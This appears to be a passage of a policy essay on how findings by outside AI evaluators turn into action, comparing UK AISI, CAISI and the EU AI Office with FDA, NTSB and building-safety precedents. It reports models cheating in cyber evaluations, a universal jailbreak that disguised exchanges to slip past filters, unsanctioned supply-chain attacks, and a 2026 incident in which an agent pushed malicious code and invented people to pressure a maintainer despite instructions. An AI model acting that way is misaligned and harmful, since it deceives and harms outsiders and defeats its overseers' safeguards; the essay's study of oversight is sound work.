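# What should happen when an outside evaluator finds a dangerous AI capability

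## What outside evaluators find and who can act on it

An outside evaluator tests AI models but is not part of the company that built them. It may be a government institute, a private testing group or another company's research team. Outside evaluators concentrate on frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose systems. They look mainly for signs that a model could help someone break into computer networks or make biological or chemical weapons, or that it could do serious damage by itself. The British government has had an institute for this work since 2023, and the United States set one up soon after. Most outside evaluators cannot order a company to do anything, so what happens after an alarming finding depends on who else hears about it and what authority they have.

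### How an evaluation works

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) gave a fairly full public account of the procedure in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024. Testers start from a risk model, a detailed path from something the AI model can do to some harm outside the laboratory, and they design the test around it. If the concern is misuse by an amateur criminal, the questions should read like an amateur's, and the institute suggests taking them from recorded sessions with such users.

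In the cheapest tests, the model answers a set of questions and a second language model marks the answers against a rubric that experts wrote. In agent tests, the testers give the model tools and let it work through a task of many steps, often a "capture the flag" exercise in which it must find an item hidden in a target computer system. In expert red teaming, specialists spend time with the model and try to get its help with, for example, the stages of a particular crime. The most laborious test is the human uplift study, which measures uplift, or how much better people do a task with the model than with existing tools such as internet search.

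UK AISI arranged these methods in tiers, so that a worrying result in a quick test leads to a slower one. A light, automated round takes one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting. A standard round with some manual work adds one to two weeks, and full red teaming adds several more.

A model can score below its ability if testers fail to draw that ability out, so they also work on elicitation: better prompts, extra training, software tools and the removal of safeguards. A low score therefore shows only that these testers, with this much effort, did not get the dangerous behaviour. In 2024 the AI Security Institute thought it was still far from being able to claim that it could elicit everything a determined attacker might. The problem persisted in 2026, when the institute reported in *Updates on AISI's work* that measured capability changes if testers let an agent use more computing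 power. Another 2026 entry records cheating by models in every one of the institute's cyber capability evaluations. Cheating may make scores too high, since a model that finds a shortcut can get credit for a skill it did not use.

### Capability, safeguards and harm

A safety test usually answers one of at least three separate questions, though people often speak of a model "failing a safety test" as if that were one kind of event.

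A dangerous-capability finding is evidence that a model can substantially help someone cause serious harm, or can cause such harm itself. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, it became the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step cyber-attack simulations. The institute also studies what models do without being told to. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had.

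Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and put filters around them. A safeguard finding is evidence that someone can get past these protections, and a technique for doing so is called a jailbreak. In February 2026, UK AISI described an automated method that generates jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. That result doesn't measure how much dangerous knowledge the systems have. Mistaking a capability result for a safeguard finding is probably more common than the reverse. Testers may have to break a model's safeguards to find the limits of its ability, so a high capability score can reflect abilities that an ordinary user would never see.

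Neither kind of test establishes how much harm would follow in the world. That depends on how many people want to do the harm, what else stands in their way, whether they could manage without the model, and how well their targets defend themselves. The AI Security Institute wrote that without detailed risk modelling it "cannot translate evaluation results into actual assessments of risks". It also thought the science too young for an outside evaluator to certify a model as safe. Uplift studies come closest to estimating this harm, but their method is still under discussion. NIST, the US standards agency, is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring uplift.

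The right response depends on what the evaluator found. A company can often patch a jailbreak in a model that is otherwise fit for use. A dangerous capability is part of the model, so the question becomes who should have access to the model. If the harm is speculative, even a striking test result may justify very little action.

### Who tests, and on whose terms

**UK AISI** relies on companies to give it access to unreleased models. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration, and it has added a research agreement with Google DeepMind (December 2025) and a partnership with Microsoft (May 2026). It can also test models that are already public.

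**CAISI**, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department, also works by agreement. It became CAISSI in the autumn of 2026, when "Super Intelligence" replaced "AI" in its name. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let the centre evaluate models before deployment, and that the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's functions, including voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. The list includes no power to stop a release or order a change.

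The American centre also has more ordinary weaknesses. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The American centre had no permanent leader in November, and two former officials told the AP that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report in The Information that three senior officials would move there. The AP also found that the centre had stopped publishing its research, though NIST still posts the centre's draft guidance and has an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model. Anyone can download and test that model without permission because its developer published its weights (the numbers that make up the trained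 model).

The United States has a second route, through its intelligence agencies. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners. By UK AISI's 2024 timings, a light round of testing, then a standard one, then several weeks of red teaming would take longer than that, though better tools may have shortened the work since.

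**The EU AI Office**, part of the European Commission, is unlike all of these because it is backed by a statute. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model in order to evaluate it. But the right to access a model does not provide the means to evaluate it. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied three joint exercises by an international network of government institutes and found that the AI Office had run tests that others designed. Kenya's institute had the opposite role in one exercise, where its researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing but the study found no record that they ran any model. The study concludes that taking part in an evaluation does not bring authority over it.

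Germany will add another government tester. Its National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create a national institute, according to LawAI's *Germany Establishes an AI Security Institute* (2026).

**Private testers** include METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour. Anyone can test a public product, subject to the company's terms, but deeper testing requires a contract. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report that these contracts are negotiated case by case and rarely public, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Several of the co-authors work at METR or Apollo, so this is partly an insider account. Payment can also make testers dependent on developers.

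This group is about to grow, because six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

**Other companies** sometimes test models too. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's released models by mutual consent. Under Order 14409, developers and the government can also choose "trusted partners" for early access, who may well find faults. The order has no published criteria for choosing them.

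### From a result to an action

Between a test result and any change in the world there are five steps, and different people may be in charge of each.

1. **Finding.** The evaluator records what the model did, and under what conditions.
2. **Judgement of seriousness.** Someone compares the result with a risk model or a threshold and decides how bad it is.
3. **Decision.** The decision-maker, meaning whoever has authority to act (the company, a regulator, a minister or a court), picks a response.
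4. **Execution.** Someone delays the launch, cuts off users or changes the safeguards. For a model on a company's own servers this is nearly always the company's staff, whoever took the decision.
5. **Review.** Someone checks whether the response worked and whether it should continue. A finding ages quickly: Brundage and colleagues think an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and want conclusions to lapse automatically when their assumptions stop being true.

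Order 14409 divides authority unevenly along this chain. The NSA director has a large part in setting the threshold and also decides which models cross it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that this leaves nobody outside able to catch an error, and proposes that federally funded research centres do the assessing. The objection is fair for the second step, but the order gives the government no authority at the third. Section 3(c) disclaims any mandatory licensing or clearance of new models, so on paper the decision stays with the developer.

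An invented case may help show how much depends on that third step. A company called Harrow has a model in use at 400 businesses and plans to open it to the public in three weeks. An outside evaluator reports that the model normally refuses to help with hacking, but with a certain jailbreak it broke into a simulated hospital network in seven of ten attempts.

If this is an advisory report, nobody is legally bound to act on it. Harrow may patch the hole, or it may reply that real hospitals have defenders and the simulation had none, and launch on time. A deployment hold would stop the public launch until somebody resolved the concern, but the 400 businesses would keep the model in the meantime, and so would any hacker with a login at one of them. Withdrawal would end that access, but it would hurt every firm that had come to rely on the model, including those using it to find their own security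 flaws.

With a mandatory fix, Harrow gets a binding order to block the jailbreak by a stated date, and the businesses carry on working. The wording of the order matters a lot, because an order that covers only this jailbreak does nothing about the next one. With public naming, the evaluator publishes the result with Harrow's name on it. This compels nobody to act, and customers, insurers and reporters decide for themselves how to respond. Attackers who read the result also learn that there is a vulnerability to look for.

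The test was the same every time, and so was the model. Who may choose among these responses today is a matter of law and contract:

| Body | Access to models | What it may do with a finding | Power to impose a hold, withdrawal or fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Voluntary agreements; public models | Advise the developer and the government; publish | None |
| CAISSI | Voluntary agreements; public models | Advise the developer and other agencies; publish | None |
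| NSA director | Voluntary, up to 30 days, under Order 14409 | Designate a model as "covered" | None under the order |
| EU AI Office | Legal right under the AI Act | Evaluate; seek corrective measures | Yes, through the Commission |
| US states | Varies; California's 2025 frontier AI act (SB 53) relies on company disclosures and incident reports | In California, the attorney general may seek civil penalties for breaches of the act | None in California's act as passed |
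| Private evaluators | Contract; public models | Advise; publish where the contract allows | None |

The American rows understate what the federal government can get by asking. On 26 June 2026 OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. It added that it did not want this to become the long-term default (RANE, *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026). Earlier in June the federal government had banned foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a ban the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic.

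The administration completed its voluntary testing framework in August but did not release it, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats the framework as voluntary in name only. The GPT-5.6 episode gives that view some support, but one company giving in to pressure is weak evidence of a licensing system, and outsiders cannot check the framework's terms. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists several unknowns, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments. The second question matters a good deal to the UK government, because UK AISI's early access to American models depends on the companies' consent.

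## Advisory reports and the duty to respond

An advisory report leaves the whole decision with whoever receives it. Recipients still follow a good deal of advice, and the invented company Harrow could have several reasons to do so. It may block the jailbreak because it would lose customers if a hospital break-in were traced to its model. It may not want a reputation for ignoring a government laboratory. If a rule requires it to reply in writing, it has to think of a reason for doing nothing, and may find that it has none. Or it may expect a regulator or legislature to impose harsher terms if it does nothing.

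UK AISI relies mostly on the developer's self-interest and concern for its reputation. American transport investigators can also rely on a duty to respond, which requires the recipient to accept the advice or give reasons for refusing it. They also have the support of regulators and Congress, who can act on what they read.

### What UK AISI tells developers before release

In its 2024 account of its methods, the AI Security Institute (AISI) described itself as a partner that checks developers' safety claims and tells them which attacks they need to defend against. Developers give it extensive access for this work. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, published in September 2025, describes how the company gave both organisations prototypes of its safeguards before release, versions of its models without protections, and the scores that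 its filters assigned during testing. With that access, a tester can work out which layer of the defence failed and give the developer a report it can use. In April 2026, AISI reported on its tests of whether pre-release snapshots of two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, would sabotage safety research.

The clearest changes date from 2025. Anthropic wrote that government testers had built a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works for many different dangerous requests, by disguising the exchange so that the filters missed it. The company rebuilt part of its safeguard architecture in response, since patching that one technique would have left similar attacks working. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports on its protections against biological misuse, and some of them led OpenAI to make engineering fixes or retrain its filters. The quickest repair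 came after CAISI chained together several weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

These accounts come from the participants and are not independent of one another. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, cites the companies' posts as evidence that CAISI is useful. The accounts are probably reliable about the repairs, because a company has little reason to invent a flaw in its own product. But outsiders can't work out a success rate, because UK AISI publishes no running count of the problems it has reported, how many the developers fixed and how many they chose not to fix. Companies were happy to write about the advice that worked, so those are the cases readers learn about.

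The repairs also all dealt with safeguard findings. Fixing a filter takes engineers' time, but the product stays on sale. It is much harder to tell what happens when the institute reports an unwelcome trait of the model itself. For instance, the institute published its result on GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks on 28 September 2026, more than three weeks after OpenAI had released the model. A developer can also decline to ask for advice at all. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic did so that month, bypassing the institute for the first time.

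### The July 2026 incident

The best-documented finding of 2026 came from an accident in one of the institute's own tests. Between 25 and 28 July, AI agents working on a hacking exercise in a simulated network reached the live internet and acted against people outside the exercise. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, lists 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model offered malicious code to a real open-source software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm, though it conceded that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on an alert person.

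AISI was partly at fault. Its staff had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the filters against misuse, a setup that ordinary customers never encounter. They had also set up some of the exercises wrongly, which gave the agent reason to believe no permitted solution existed. AISI wrote that it had not revisited its judgement about internet access quickly enough as models improved. Its security team noticed odd traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. They then told GitHub, which hosts the project, and the other people affected.

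The firmest changes that followed were at UK AISI itself, which was acting on its own advice and so had nobody else to persuade. Its testers now have to justify internet access each time, and staff check that a task can be solved by the intended route. The institute is also building a system to monitor tests as they run.

Anthropic's first statement, carried in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate such agents safely. By the end of August, the company had given a fuller response in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which covers containment, monitoring and its work with outside evaluators. But Anthropic was also responding to three cases of its own, disclosed on 30 July, in which Claude models had got into real computer systems during testing, so UK AISI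 deserves at most some of the credit for those changes.

On 23 October the institute and the company each published an analysis of why the model had attacked. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in a simulation with no internet connection. They added up to 16 notes to the model's summary of its own work, making it increasingly clear that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Mythos 5 still attacked in every run with all 16 notes. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Yet when asked directly, the model often said that the attack would harm a real person. In 100 other invented scenarios, six of the eight models they tested sometimes tried to attack an outsider, so the problem is not limited to one company.

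Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) accepted the basic facts and found unsanctioned actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs. Deutscher's *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* (2026) reports that the company's researchers suspect a kind of momentum, in which the model takes its own earlier steps as a sign that somebody has approved the route. Anthropic and UK AISI differ on why newer Claude models attacked less. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed, while UK AISI cannot rule out that those models recognised a test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they lack the information about training that would settle the question. Only the developer has that information, so an outside adviser has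 to depend on the developer for it.

No law required Anthropic to take part. The two organisations exchanged findings as they worked and agreed terms under which a few researchers on each side could read the full records, and UK AISI is giving METR access for an independent review. Anthropic had reasons to cooperate. The incident was publicly associated with the company, which had also seen a government act on concerns about safeguards. Jones recounts that the export ban that summer followed Commerce Department concerns that users could get round the guardrails.

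### When the recipient is a regulator

UK AISI mostly advises companies, which have a commercial stake in the answer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives advice as a regulator that can keep a drug off the market and has its own scientists to judge the advice. For a difficult decision, it can convene a committee of outside doctors, statisticians and patient representatives, who hear from the company and the agency's reviewers and then vote in public on questions the agency has written. The FDA still makes the final decision. A provision Congress added in 1997 gives the responsible official 90 days after the committee's recommendation to tell the affected parties what the agency has decided, or why it has not decided yet. The official must also document the reasons for the final decision.

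Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019, *Milbank Quarterly*) compared the recommendations of FDA advisory committees from 2008 to 2015 with the agency's later actions. The FDA disagreed with its committees 22% of the time. In about three quarters of those cases it was stricter, for example by rejecting a drug that the committee had backed.

A later study is less reassuring. Daval and colleagues (2023), in *JAMA Health Forum*, looked at votes from 2010 to 2021 and found that the FDA approved 97% of the new drugs its committees favoured and about a third of those they voted against. The two studies' results may differ partly because a company can come back with more data, so a drug that counts as refused in one year may count as approved a few years later. The approval rate after negative votes is still the more worrying figure for AI evaluation, where the advice is usually a warning.

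High agreement between the agency and its advisory committee does not show that the advice changed anybody's mind, because both look at the same trials and agency staff write the briefing papers. The agency can also ask for advice less often. Daval and colleagues counted 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021.

The FDA's approval of Aduhelm, Biogen's treatment for Alzheimer's disease, is the best-known case of the agency overriding a warning from its advisers. In 2019 Biogen stopped two large, almost identical trials because an interim analysis suggested both would fail. When the company analysed a fuller set of data, one trial seemed to show a small benefit at the high dose and the other showed none. In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Of the eleven members, ten voted no and one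 was uncertain.

The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021 by a different route, accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the market based on its effect on a measurable sign that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Here the sign was the clearing of amyloid plaques, which are protein deposits in the brain. The agency had not asked the committee whether clearing plaques was reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and its staff had told members at the meeting that they were not relying on amyloid in that way. Three members of the committee resigned after the approval.

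The FDA did respond by publishing its reasons, but they did not answer the objection that its advisers had voted on. In December 2022 investigators for two House committees described the approval process as "rife with irregularities". By then Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, had limited coverage of the drug to patients in clinical trials. Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would give up Aduhelm. Advice given in public can reach a second decision-maker after the first has rejected it, and Medicare's own judgement of the evidence was much closer to the advisory committee's than to the FDA's.

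### How the NTSB gets answers

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and serious railway, road, marine and pipeline accidents in the United States. It cannot write a safety rule, ground an aircraft or fine an airline. Regulators such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) hold those powers, while the board depends on a procedure for its influence.

After an accident, the board's investigators collect evidence with help from people who understand the equipment, supplied by the companies, unions and regulators involved. These parties do not write the analysis, and the board keeps their lawyers and insurers out. The board members then vote at a public meeting on the probable cause and a set of recommendations. Every recommendation has a number, a named recipient and a specific action, so recipients cannot easily claim later that the advice was meant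 for somebody else.

Since the mid-1970s, federal law has given the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the FAA, 90 days to answer each recommendation in writing. The answer must state whether the department will carry out the recommendation in full, in part or not at all. It must include a timetable for anything the department agrees to do and detailed reasons for anything it refuses. Manufacturers, states and trade associations are asked to respond in the same way, but the statute does not require them to.

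The board publishes the replies and grades them. A recommendation stays open, with its latest grade, until the recipient has done the work or the board gives up and closes it as "unacceptable action". Without this follow-up, a recipient could satisfy the law by sending a reply and then do nothing.

For years the board has said that recipients adopt around 80% of its recommendations. That figure is generous, because the board grades its own results and some of the recommendations are surely easy to adopt. It also doesn't show how long adoption can take. After a head-on collision at Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, the board began pressing for technology that stops trains automatically. Congress made such systems compulsory on major lines in October 2008, a month after a commuter train ran a red signal at Chatsworth, California, in a crash that killed 25 people. The railways finished installing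 them in 2020. The board's contribution was a detailed proposal, which it had kept ready for almost four decades before Congress forced the railways to act.

Some recipients refuse to do what the board recommends. In May 1999 the *Miss Majestic*, a "duck boat" converted from a wartime amphibious truck, flooded and sank on a lake in Arkansas. Thirteen people died, several trapped under the canopy. In 2002 the board asked the Coast Guard to require that such boats have enough built-in buoyancy to stay afloat when flooded, and that operators remove the canopies from boats without it. The Coast Guard was then part of the Department of Transportation, so the duty to respond applied. The Coast Guard had issued guidance on canopies but made neither measure compulsory, and the board closed the recommendations with the status "unacceptable action".

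On 19 July 2018 another duck boat, *Stretch Duck 7*, sank in a storm near Branson, Missouri, killing 17 of the 31 people aboard. The board mainly blamed the operator for staying on the water after a severe weather warning, but it listed the Coast Guard's failure to act on buoyancy and canopies among the contributing causes. Congress ordered new rules in late 2022, and the Coast Guard issued them in 2023.

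The duty to respond did not save anyone at Branson, but it left a dated record of what the Coast Guard had known and declined to do. That record probably made the second round of reform quicker than the first. A government that relies on a duty to respond has to accept that some recipients will decline to act and give mistaken reasons for it.

### Champlain Towers South

Champlain Towers South was a 12-storey block of 136 apartments on the beach at Surfside, Florida, near Miami. The owners elected a board of residents to govern it. In 2018, with the building's 40-year safety recertification approaching, the board hired the engineering firm Morabito Consultants to survey it.

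The firm's report of October 2018 described failed waterproofing under the pool deck and the entrance drive. The builders had laid the deck flat, so water stood on it and soaked in, and the concrete slab below had suffered "major structural damage". The engineers warned that unless the owners replaced the waterproofing in the near future, the deterioration would expand exponentially. They also recorded cracked and crumbling concrete in the garage. They did not write that the building was in danger of collapse, and they set no deadline for starting work. They estimated that the repairs would cost about $9 million.

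A board member sent the report to the town's building official, who told residents at a meeting that November that the building was in very good shape, according to minutes that NPR obtained. The owners then argued about the scope and cost of the repairs, and most of the board resigned in 2019. In April 2021 the board's president wrote to the owners that the damage had become significantly worse since the survey. The bill had grown to about $15 million, and households owed between $80,000 and more than $300,000 each. Payments were due to begin on 1 July. At about 1:20 a.m. on 24 June, a large part of the building collapsed, and 98 people died.

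The federal investigation makes the collapse more complicated than a case of good advice ignored. NIST has been studying it since 2021, and between 2023 and 2025 its investigators reported that the failure most likely began in the pool deck, minutes before the tower came down. The deck had been too weak from the start because its design did not meet the building code of its time. Later landscaping and paving had added weight, and corrosion had weakened it further.

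The 2018 engineers had therefore identified the right part of the building but only one of its problems. New waterproofing would not have corrected an under-strength slab. If crews had stripped the deck in 2019, they might have noticed how little was holding it up, or at least taken the weight off it while they worked. Similarly, when an evaluator reports one jailbreak or one alarming run of an AI model, the recipient learns where to look but may need to investigate beyond what the report covers.

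Florida changed the law in May 2022. Condominium buildings of three or more storeys now need a structural inspection at 30 years and every ten years after that. Local officials can require the first inspection at 25 years, for instance if the building is near salt water. If the inspector finds substantial deterioration, the building needs a second, more detailed inspection. The inspector sends the report to the owners' association and the local building official, and every owner gets a summary. Repairs must begin within 365 days of the second report. If the association cannot show that it has scheduled or begun them, the local authority must decide whether the building is fit to live in.

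The legislature also changed how repairs were funded. Associations had been free to vote against saving for major repairs, and many did, so the law stopped them from waiving reserves for structural work. Some owners then faced sudden bills they could not pay. In 2025 the legislature gave associations more time and let them use loans in place of savings, but it kept the repair deadline. It is too soon to know whether the system has prevented a collapse, but a board that receives such a report today can no longer spend two and a half years debating it.

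### What separates advice that works from advice that is filed

Whether advice is followed probably depends most on how much the fix demands of the recipient. OpenAI could fix ChatGPT Agent in a day, and the fix removed an embarrassment. The owners at Surfside had to vote to charge themselves several years' income for work on a garage ceiling. The quality of the advice seems to matter less than one would hope, since the drug committee on Aduhelm was close to unanimous and its advice was not followed. UK AISI's record is encouraging about fixes that demand little, but it provides little evidence about more demanding ones, because none of the documented changes from 2025 required a developer to give up a launch date.

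Advice that is expensive to follow needs to be read by someone other than the person who would have to pay for it. The town official at Surfside had the engineers' report but was not obliged to act on it. Recipients of the NTSB's letters know that members of Congress, reporters and lawyers litigating the next accident can all read their replies.

A deadline for replying helps only if somebody follows it up. In England and Wales, coroners must write to any person or organisation that they believe could prevent further deaths. The recipient has 56 days to respond but faces no penalty for failing to do so. Researchers at the Preventable Deaths Tracker, which the epidemiologist Georgia Richards founded to follow these letters, have found many with no published reply. The formal duty is much like the duty to respond to the NTSB, but the NTSB has staff who chase the reply, grade it and keep the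 file open.

Frontier AI has no close equivalent of this duty to respond. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but not to respond to their findings. Such a duty would be fairly easy to add. The evaluator would number each finding and address it to a named executive, who would have to accept it in full or in part, or reject it with reasons. The evaluator would then grade the response and publish the grade, but until the developer had fixed the vulnerability, it would withhold any details that could help an attacker. The grades would at least provide a success rate, which UK AISI's record lacks.

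A duty to respond faces two serious objections. A developer that shares its unreleased models voluntarily may share less once every finding creates a public obligation, and UK AISI has no legal right of access. The replies might also get worse. Engineers at the developer and the evaluator now talk directly, sometimes daily, and a formal duty would bring in lawyers who would try to admit as little as possible. The NTSB partly avoids these problems because Congress gave it the power to demand evidence and barred the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. An AI evaluator would probably need similar provisions.

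The NTSB's 90-day timetable is reasonable for aircraft that are already flying, but it would be too slow here. Harrow's launch is three weeks away, and early access under Order 14409 lasts 30 days at most. A reply on day 90 would describe a model that the public had been using for two months. To be useful before a launch, the duty would have to require Harrow to respond before releasing the model, which is already a short deployment hold.

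## Holding a release until a concern is settled

What happens if the launch date arrives while the people checking the model are still undecided matters at least as much as who may impose a deployment hold, though most arguments about holds are about the latter.

### Two defaults

An objection rule lets a developer release a model on the planned date unless someone with authority objects in time, while an approval rule makes the developer wait until someone with authority agrees. The two rules lead to different results only when the checker is slow or unsure, which is probably most of the time with frontier models.

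Suppose Harrow plans to launch its model in three weeks, but the regulator with power over the launch needs five weeks to decide whether the simulated hospital was realistic enough to justify concern. Under an objection rule, Harrow launches on time and real hospitals are exposed to the risk for at least two weeks. Under an approval rule, Harrow loses two weeks of sales, and customers who wanted the model to find holes in their own networks go without it during that time.

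The default also affects who has to do the work. A regulator that must object has to find the problem before the deadline, so a developer can gain by sending its evidence late and including little detail. If the regulator must approve, the developer has a strong incentive to send a full file, but the regulator loses little by delaying its decision. A shortage of staff therefore lets dangerous products through under an objection rule and creates a queue under an approval rule.

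Officials may well prefer to delay a release. When a product they allowed hurts people, reporters can find the victims much more easily than they can find the people a delayed product would have helped.

### How the FDA stops a drug trial

The FDA uses both rules, one after the other. A company that wants to try a new drug on people sends the agency its animal results, an account of how it makes the drug and a plan for the trial. The trial may begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects. To object, the agency issues a clinical hold, an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend one already running.

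Federal regulations limit the grounds on which the FDA may hold a trial. It may hold a first, small trial if volunteers would face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, or if the doctors running the trial are not qualified. It may also hold the trial if the brochure describing the drug to those doctors is misleading or materially incomplete, or if the company has not supplied enough information to assess the risks. A further ground covers trials for life-threatening diseases that exclude people because they could have children. The agency may also hold a later, larger trial if its design clearly cannot answer the question it is meant to answer.

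The FDA can object on the ground of insufficient information without showing that the drug is dangerous. It only has to show that the application does not contain enough information to judge. A company that submits an application with too little information can therefore lose its start date, which removes much of the advantage it would otherwise get from an objection rule.

A hold can be partial. The FDA may let one trial proceed and stop another, cap the dose, or let patients already taking the drug continue but bar new ones. Under a full hold on a running trial, patients normally stop taking the drug unless the agency decides that stopping would be worse for them.

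Unless patients are in immediate and serious danger, the FDA is supposed to try to resolve the problem with the company before ordering a hold. It can give the order by telephone but must explain the reasons in writing within 30 days. Once the company has answered every listed problem, the FDA has 30 days to reply. A new trial can start if the FDA doesn't respond within the first month, but a trial on hold stays stopped until the agency lifts the hold, even if its reply is late. This seems a sensible way to divide the burden, because only companies with an identified problem have to wait for permission.

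Holds are fairly uncommon. Of about 1,400 applications that the FDA's main drug centre received in the 2013 fiscal year, it put about 9% on hold (Lapteva and Pariser, 2016, *Journal of Investigative Medicine*). Holds on cell and gene therapies lasted roughly six months on average in a sample of about 30 (Wills, Drago and Pietrusko, 2023). Those therapies are unusually hard to make and test, and the sample includes only holds that companies announced, so the average for ordinary drugs may be shorter. The FDA's 30 days for a reply can account for only part of such a delay, because the company often has to run new tests or change its manufacturing first.

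The end of a hold may prove little about safety, as the history of Gilead's cancer drug magrolimab shows. In January 2022 the FDA partially held trials that combined it with an older drug, because unexpected serious reactions were more common in some groups of patients than in others. Existing patients could continue, but Gilead could not enrol new ones. The agency lifted most of the restrictions that April after reviewing more data. In February 2024 Gilead stopped a late-stage trial in leukaemia after the results showed no benefit and a higher risk of death, and the FDA then imposed a full hold on the drug's trials in leukaemia and a related blood disease. When the agency lifted the first hold, it had judged that the evidence no longer justified stopping, which is a much weaker judgement than finding the drug safe.

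An objection rule is easier to accept for a drug trial than for a public launch. A first trial usually involves a few dozen volunteers under medical supervision, so a mistake by the FDA harms a limited number of people, while Harrow's launch has no such limit. The nearest equivalent would be a release to a small group of vetted companies. Volunteers in a drug trial can suffer the side effects that the trial is looking for, but vetted companies are unlikely to attack a hospital, so a month without attacks by 20 of them is weak evidence about what criminals would do.

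### When the company has to prove its case

The company needs FDA approval to sell the drug. It must provide "substantial evidence" that the drug works, normally from well-controlled trials, and show that the drug is safe for its intended use. The FDA aims to decide on most new drugs within ten months of accepting the application for review, or six months for a priority drug. If the FDA misses the target, the drug stays off the market until it is approved.

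Congress had originally chosen an objection rule for sales too. Under a 1938 law, an application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA acted, and the agency could extend the period to 180 days. In September 1960 the company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer who reviewed the application, thought the safety data were poor. She repeatedly told Merrell that its application was incomplete, and each time the company had to resubmit it and the 60 days started again. She still had not let the application take effect in November 1961, when the German manufacturer withdrew the drug because it was causing severe birth defects.

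The law let companies sell a drug unless the FDA objected, but Kelsey had used the rule about incomplete applications to make Merrell wait for something close to approval. This worked because she was stubborn, and another reviewer might have run out of time. She also had no control over the tablets Merrell distributed for supposed research, which went to more than 1,000 American doctors and, through them, to about 20,000 patients. In 1962 Congress required companies to get FDA approval before selling a drug and to prove that it worked, and gave the agency authority over human trials.

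The approval rule also kept patients waiting. By the late 1980s the FDA commonly took two years or more to review a new drug, and people with AIDS were protesting outside its offices. A 1992 law let the agency charge companies fees to hire reviewers, in return for targets on review speed. Median approval times roughly halved within the decade. The statute's standard of proof had not changed, so much of the earlier delay had probably come from a shortage of reviewers.

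### The queue at Gateway 2

England adopted an approval rule for tall residential buildings after the fire at Grenfell Tower, a London block where 72 people died in June 2017. The flames spread up combustible cladding that contractors had added in a recent refurbishment. Judith Hackitt, the engineer who led the government's review, wanted fixed points at which a project would stop until the authorities were satisfied. The Building Safety Act 2022 provided the legal basis for this system, in which the stopping points are called gateways. Gateway 1 comes at the planning stage, Gateway 2 before construction and Gateway 3 before people move in.

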